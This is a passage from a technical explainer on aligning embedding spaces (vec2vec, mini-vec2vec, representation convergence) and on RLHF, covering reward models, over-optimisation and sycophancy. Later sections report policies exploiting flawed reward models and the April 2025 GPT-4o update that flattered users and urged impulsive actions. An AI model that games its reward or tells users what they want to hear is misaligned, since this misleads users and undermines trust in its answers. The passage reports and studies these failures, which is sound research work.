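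An exact match is a strict test, so they also measured how much the networks differ by comparing their eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a network is connected. The measure is 0 when the eigenvalues are the same. The table shows it alongside the percentage of test words that each of two methods translated correctly. One is the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues. The other starts from words spelled the same in both languages and applies Procrustes to them.

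| Languages | Adversarial, no pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs | Difference between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
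| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

The adversarial method fails completely for the three pairs whose networks differ most. The score for Finnish stayed at zero even with a larger corpus of 1.7 billion words. Results also became much worse when the two sets of embeddings came from texts on different subjects or from different embedding algorithms.

The middle columns show two problems. A crude set of pairs yields a usable map from English to Greek, which translates 43 per cent of words, but the adversarial search misses it. Søgaard and colleagues note that about one run in ten reaches the level of Turkish for these languages, so the failure is partly due to unstable training. But even with pairs, Finnish and Estonian score far below Spanish, which suggests that no rotation fits them well.

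### Vec2vec: from words to whole texts

Word embeddings are easier to match than embeddings of whole texts because most words in one language have a counterpart in the other. Whole texts have no shared vocabulary of this kind, and two collections of passages may not have a single text in common.

Jha and colleagues designed vec2vec for this situation. Small neural networks called adapters connect each model's space to a shared latent space, an intermediate space that belongs to neither model. Input adapters $A_1$ and $A_2$ lead into it, a network $T$ common to both models processes the result, and output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ lead back out. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is

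$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1$$

where the steps run from right to left. $F_2=B_1\circ T\circ A_2$ translates the other way. A vector can also return to its own space, through $R_1=B_1\circ T\circ A_1$ or $R_2=B_2\circ T\circ A_2$. Training combines four kinds of loss:

- The adversarial losses use discriminators, as in word translation. Two of them compare translated vectors with real ones in the output spaces, and two more work on the latent space, where vectors from both models should look alike.
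- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between a vector $x$ and $R_1(x)$, and likewise for the other model. It keeps the latent space from losing information.
- The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between $x$ and $F_2(F_1(x))$. A vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- The distance-preservation loss penalises translations whose pairwise similarities don't fit those of the target space.

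The adversarial losses can't match individual texts on their own, because they compare only the overall distributions of embeddings. A map could pair texts with the wrong counterparts and still produce the right distribution. Jha and colleagues tested the parts of the translator between the models GTE and GTR by removing them one at a time. The full method matched 91 per cent of texts correctly, but it matched almost none without the cycle-consistency loss, the distance-preservation loss or the adversarial loss on the latent space.

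For each pair of models, the researchers trained a translator on embeddings of 1 million passages per model. The passages were 64 tokens long and came from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and no passage appeared in both sets. To test a translator, they embedded 8,192 new texts with both models, translated the source vectors and checked how often the target vector nearest to each translation was the one for the same text. They also tested the translators on 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records. The table shows the share of correct matches for some model pairs.

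| Translation | Wikipedia answers and queries | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Stella to GTR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On text like that used in training, 18 of vec2vec's 20 translations scored above 0.9. Six of the 20 were easy because they were between GTE, E5 and Stella, which all build on BERT and whose vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other 14, untranslated vectors matched no better than chance, but vec2vec still scored above 0.9 on 12 of them.

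The medical records are a harder test because their vocabulary hardly occurs in the training text. Between models built on different base models, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. From Granite to GTE, the right record ranked 346th out of 8,192 on average, which is far better than the 4,096th expected by chance but of little use for finding the record. The average cosine between the translation and the right vector was still 0.85, the same as for tweets. The ranking was probably poor because medical records lie close together, so a translation can land near the right one but nearer to many others. Translating from GTE to E5 lowered the share of records matched from 98 per cent, using the untranslated vectors, to 54 per cent.

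Training was also unreliable. Of 15 runs for two models built on different base models, only three reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, so the published figures come from the best of several attempts. Reducing the number of embeddings from one of the two models from 1 million to 50,000 lowered accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.81, but with 10,000 it was 0.01.

Jha and colleagues warn that translated embeddings can reveal sensitive details of the original texts, so organisations have reason to protect stored embeddings as carefully as the texts.

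### Mini-vec2vec: back to a rotation

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adapters and discriminators with a single linear map, which the method keeps close to orthogonal. The main problem is again to find some pairs to start from. Dar's solution is to match groups of texts before matching individual ones:

1. A clustering program sorts the texts in each space into 20 groups and finds the centre of each group.
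2. For each space, the program makes a table of the cosines between the 20 centres. It then looks for the order of the second model's centres that makes the two tables agree best.
3. It describes every text by its similarities to the matched centres. Since these descriptions are comparable across the two spaces, the program can look up the nearest texts in the other space and average their vectors to get an approximate partner.
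4. It solves the Procrustes problem for these approximate pairs, then repeats the matching and fitting to improve the map.

If $S^A$ and $S^B$ are the two tables of cosines and $\pi$ is a way of pairing the centres, the second step maximises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

A single attempt often goes wrong, so the program carries out the first two steps 30 times and combines the results.

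The whole procedure used 60,000 texts and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. It matched 96 to 100 per cent of texts in all 20 translations, and raised the weakest one, E5 to GTR, from 82 to 96 per cent. For one pair of models, the procedure needed 30 groups instead of 20 to work consistently. Dar ran the comparison on the same kind of text as the main vec2vec experiment, so it doesn't show whether a linear map works better on medical records.

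The result suggests that, for these models and this kind of text, most of the difference between the two spaces is a rotation. The fit is still far from exact, since after subtracting each space's average vector, Dar found cosines of only about 0.5 to 0.7 between mapped vectors and their true partners. This is enough to pick the right text out of 8,192 because the other candidates are usually much further away.

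### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024 by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, gives a reason to expect independently trained models to arrange texts alike. It holds that neural networks become more alike as they grow more capable, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The hypothesis covers networks with different architectures and training data, and even networks for images and for text. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which networks that share an objective and a type of data converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without paired examples.

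Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec support this stronger version for ordinary text, but provide less support for convergence across types of data. Vec2vec's translations to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, matched between 0 and 72 per cent of texts.

Most of the evidence on the original hypothesis comes from similarity scores between models. Researchers give two models the same items, or matched items such as pictures and their captions, and compare the resulting embeddings in one of two main ways. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities, so it reflects the global arrangement of the embeddings.

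Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that large models can get high similarity scores by chance. For two unrelated models, the expected CKA score grows with the number of entries in each vector relative to the number of items. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. Its chance level for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items is $k/(n-1)$, which is 1 per cent for 10 neighbours and 1,001 items. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more chances of a high score because the number of comparisons rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 6,400 for two 80-layer models.

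To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one model so that the pairing becomes meaningless, and compute the highest score again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold $c$ that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-c}{s_{\max}-c}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.2. After this correction, most of the convergence in CKA and other global measures disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, although the distances to those neighbours did not agree. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

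Two later papers dispute this reading. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA because it is local and ignores exact distances. To separate these effects, they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. These trees describe the global arrangement but, like neighbour overlap, record only which items are linked. The trees became more alike in more capable models even after calibration, while agreement on distances was weaker both locally and globally. On this view, models converge on which items are related, even at the global scale, but not on the exact distances between them.

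In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both results. They show that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, using the original study's preprocessing, the calibrated CKA trend with language-model size kept its sign. They also note that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the local one. They say that global convergence remains an open question and don't claim to have established it.

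All sides accept that models share many nearest neighbours. To explain this, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suppose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that each item has a small number of attributes, and that a model's vector for the item is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one per attribute. Items that share many attributes would then be close together in every good model. The weights and directions may vary between models, so distances across the whole space can differ. They also found that language models and text embedding models agree more closely on frequent words than on rare ones. This fits the poor results for medical records, although the vec2vec experiments didn't test that explanation.

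The dispute matters for embedding alignment because a rotation preserves all distances. It can match two spaces only as closely as their distances agree, so shared neighbours alone would not be enough.

### Similar representations, different answers

Models with similar representations may still use them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

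Models had more similar middle-layer representations when they gave different answers to a problem (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Representations were also more similar on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed have to work alike.

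The exact scores should be read cautiously because Usama and Chang compared only a few hundred problems at a time, using vectors with thousands of entries, and Gröger and colleagues found that chance scores are high under those conditions. Models with random parameters scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained models in the same comparison, so part of the similarity comes from the architecture. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to explain this way because it occurs within the same models. But the late layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the drop may reflect different ways of writing an answer rather than different reasoning. The finding about differing answers doesn't depend on that division of the layers, and it shows that models can represent a question similarly and still respond to it differently.

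### What a distance-preserving map leaves out

Even a perfect match between the shapes of two embedding spaces can pair the wrong replies. Suppose a model places four replies at the corners of a square. The two on the right are kind and the two on the left are cruel, while the top two are long and the bottom two are short. A second model also arranges these replies in a square, but nobody has labelled its corners.

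There are 24 ways to pair the four corners of one square with those of the other, and eight of them preserve all the distances. The first corner can go to any of the four corners. The next can go to either corner adjacent to that one, and the distances then fix the other two. These eight matchings are the four rotations and four reflections of the square.

Only one of the eight ways to match the squares is correct. A left–right reflection pairs each kind reply with the cruel reply of the same length, and a quarter turn matches the kindness axis of one space to the length axis of the other. But all eight lay one square exactly over the other, so a discriminator could not tell them apart, and a vector translated there and back would return to its starting point. The losses of vec2vec would therefore be equally low for all eight. Nothing in the geometry marks one end of the kindness axis as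 "good". One known pair would reduce the eight possibilities to two, and a second pair from a neighbouring corner would identify the correct one.

Real spaces are rarely so symmetric. If the corner at (1, 1) of a square centred on (0, 0) moves to (2, 1), each corner has a different set of distances to the others, so only one matching remains. Collections of real texts are similarly irregular, with large and small topics, dense and sparse regions, and some subjects closer together than others. Dar relies on this irregularity in assuming that the similarities between 20 cluster centres are enough to identify them. The high scores on ordinary text suggest that the assumption usually holds, so a program can often work out which vectors stand for kind replies in both models.

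What it can't work out is whether to prefer them. Suppose someone labels replies as kind or cruel and finds a direction $w$ in the source space for which $w\cdot x$ is high when a reply $x$ is kind. An orthogonal map carries this direction over without loss:

$$(Ww)\cdot(Wx)=w^\top W^\top Wx=w\cdot x$$

The mapped direction $Ww$ therefore picks out kind replies in the target space just as well. The map also carries over $-w$, which picks out cruel replies equally well, so a person has to choose between the two directions. The map $W^*=UV^\top$ depends only on the two sets of embeddings, so a developer who wants kind replies and one who wants cruel replies would compute the same map. Computing it doesn't change either model's parameters, so a model that generates text gives every response the same probability as before.

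## How RLHF changes what a model says, and where it fails

Unlike embedding alignment, RLHF changes how likely a model is to give each response. It treats the model as a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training raises the probability of responses that people tend to prefer.

The standard procedure has three stages. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples of good responses, fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT this way, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats their version as the canonical recipe.

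### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, people write good responses to a set of prompts and the base model trains to reproduce them. If a response $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. This is the pretraining loss applied to answers, and the resulting model is the starting point for the other two stages.

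The loss treats the written response as the only right one. If a labeler wrote that dough should rise "until it has doubled in size", the loss depends only on the probability of those words. It is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "until it is twice as big" or to a wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their models became worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, but further passes still improved the ratings that people gave the models' responses.

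### The reward model

In the second stage, labelers see several responses to the same prompt and rank them. A reward model learns from these rankings to give any response a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between the numbers and the rankings is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the response that a labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, the model puts the probability of that preference at

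$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss has the same form as InfoNCE with two candidates.

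The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The team built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model by removing the layer that produces token probabilities and training the network to output a single number. Developers make embedding models from language models in a similar way, but a reward model reads the prompt and response together and learns its output from people's choices. Each labeler ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as separate examples. Processing all the pairs from a prompt in one step stopped the overfitting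 and saved computation.

Labelers often disagree, which limits how well any reward model can predict their preferences. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 per cent. A reward model gives each response only one score, so it cannot represent two groups of people who want different things from the same prompt.

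### The objective and its optimum

The third stage trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from the first stage. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

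Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy itself produces the response. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

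It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The reward model is only an approximation, so without the penalty the policy could drift towards strange responses that happen to score well.

The best possible policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

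The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is optimal, rearrange its definition into $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$ and substitute that for the reward. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*\big)$$

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

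Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Each response's new probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the sum of these products for all three responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Weight, β = 1 | New probability, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
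|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 5.46 | 0.66 |

The average reward is 0.5 under the reference model, 1.06 at $\beta=1$ and 1.59 at $\beta=0.5$. Halving $\beta$ also raises the divergence from 0.30 to 1.06. At $\beta=1$ the response with the highest reward is still not the most likely one, because the reference model rarely gave it.

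A response that the reference model would never give has a weight of zero whatever its reward. In this idealised form, RLHF only changes how often the model gives responses it could already give.

### Training on the model's own responses

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum would run over every possible text. Developers approach the optimum by sampling instead. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. A training step goes roughly as follows:

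1. The program picks a prompt, and the current model writes a response to it.
2. The reward model reads both and gives a score. The program subtracts a KL penalty, which it calculates for each token.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates what score to expect.
4. The program adjusts the language model so that the response becomes more likely if it did better than expected, and less likely if it did worse.

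Leaving out PPO's limits on the size of an update, the direction of the change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big],\qquad R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $b(x)$ is the expected score and $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that most increases the response's log-probability. In the example above, the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the expected score is 0.5. Response A then gets a factor of −0.5, B gets 0.5 and C gets 1.5. But C comes up in only about one sample in ten at first, and the policy can't learn that C earns a high reward until it has produced it.

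RLHF trains the model on responses that it samples itself, each judged as an answer to its prompt. For example, "About an hour" may earn a high reward as an answer to a question about dough and a low one as an answer to a question about tax. Because the responses change as the policy changes, training can correct mistakes that the model actually makes. SFT does not sample from the model, because it trains on responses that other people wrote. The usual contrastive training also uses existing texts rather than ones the network generates. DPO, which applies the formula for the optimum directly to preference pairs, can also train without fresh samples.

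### InstructGPT

The three datasets behind InstructGPT were small by the standards of pretraining:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | A written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing, since the reward model scored the responses |

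OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank the responses. It chose them with a test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful output. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. About 57 per cent of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent were classification or question-answering tasks of the kind that public benchmarks cover.

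Labelers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Prompts written for InstructGPT may put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

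Most of these comparisons combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with the model from the first stage separates them, and InstructGPT won that comparison about 73 per cent of the time. The choice of prompts mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions, and these versions did worse than the model trained on the labelers' demonstrations.

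Other improvements were uneven. In tasks such as summarization, where the response should use only information from the input, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no better without that request. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias.

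Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully restore the scores and reduced the reward considerably. Mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, though some of the drop remained. The released method included this mixture. Its training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

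InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also said there was no way to predict accurately what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may have learned to favour cautious wording even where a plain answer was available.

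### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which Lambert describes as many stages that combine SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Preference training, which includes RLHF and DPO, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. RLVR improves performance on tasks whose results a program can check.

RLVR can use the same objective as RLHF with a different source of reward. A program might give 1 point if the answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it isn't, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. If the reference model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimum multiplies the weight of correct responses by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the success rate to 45 per cent. Labelers don't have to compare responses, but the method needs a task whose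 result a program can check, and no program can determine which of two letters of condolence is better.

The name RLVR comes from the 2024 work on Tülu 3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 made the method widely known. Lambert estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 per cent of the total, and that pretraining its base model took 2.8 million. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Post-training therefore accounts for a growing share of the compute used to train a leading model, and much of the growth comes from RLVR.

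Preference training relies less on people than it did in 2022. With AI feedback, a language model compares or grades responses in place of human labelers. Developers can give the judging model written principles, as in constitutional AI, or a rubric for one particular prompt. These judgements are cheaper than human ones, and developers can collect far more of them. People still influence the outcome by choosing the judge and writing the principles, so a badly worded principle can affect every comparison made with it.

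A company may combine several of these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It fine-tuned a base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. In a simple version of such a scheme, the total reward is a weighted sum

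$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is one of the signals and $w_k$ is its weight. The weights are choices that the developer makes, and changing them changes which responses the optimum favours even if every signal stays the same.

### Over-optimising the reward

A policy can score higher on a reward model without being better by human standards. Measuring the gap is expensive because it takes many human judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a "gold" model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and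 checked the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score followed

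$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$ with invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$. At $d=5$ it is back to zero, no better than before optimisation. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and then tested its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10.

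Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation because they performed better to begin with, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies.

Random error in the reward model can explain part of this. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, choosing responses with high proxy scores selects for favorable noise as much as for quality. On average, the true reward then rises half as much as the proxy score. Under this model the true reward would never fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause too. One possibility is that a feature that accompanied good responses in the training data, such as a thorough explanation, stops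 being a sign of quality once the policy pushes it to extremes.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping the training early. The score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. The team warns that this result may depend on their settings. It is plausible because the penalty limits how far the policy can follow the reward model but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

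Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the responses, and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted their win rates well. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

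Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If a policy may diverge from the reference by at most $K$, and someone has collected $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

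$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second limit is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. A policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one among them, and the best of $n$ normal draws rises only with the square root of $\log n$. When $K$ has passed the second limit, further divergence can't bring any more true reward, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good.

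To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models on them. The best true reward they could reach grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when the number of comparisons rises 500-fold. In the main experiment, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line.

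The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore good, but the exact curve is less certain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent of the variation in the same experiment, and fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written instead of doing reinforcement learning.

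### Sycophancy

A reward model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear even when it is false or unwise. If labelers like responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy then agrees more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the optimum to work out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that don't. Let $q$ be the share of agreeing responses under the reference model, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and other responses. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

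$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If the reference model never agrees with the false belief, $q$ is zero and RLHF has no sycophancy to amplify.

When $\beta$ is large, optimisation is weak, and whether a group of responses becomes more or less common usually depends on whether its average reward is higher than the other group's. Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose 80 per cent of responses correct the user and all score 1. The other 20 per cent agree with the user, and one in ten of those is charming enough to score 4, while the rest score 0. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, and at $\beta=4$ their share falls slightly, to about 19 per cent. At $\beta=1$ it rises to 37 per cent, because the few charming responses are weighted by $e^4$, about 55, while the correcting responses are weighted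 by $e$, about 2.7. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to decline.

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the comparisons, since optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. Their experiments with several models and datasets found that higher rewards for agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration. They derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty requires a way to recognise when a response agrees with a false belief.

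The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave an early assessment of the cause a few days later. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks that each of these changes may have contributed, and believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and adding them to the weighted sum shifted the total reward towards what users liked at that moment.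 The ratings are therefore a likely cause, but they have not been proven to be the only one.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but the new signal rewarded something close to user approval, so their reactions could not show that approval was the wrong target. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead because the users had reacted well. It has since said that it will add such tests and that behaviour problems can block a release even when the metrics look good.

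### Reward hacking and the state of alignment in late 2026

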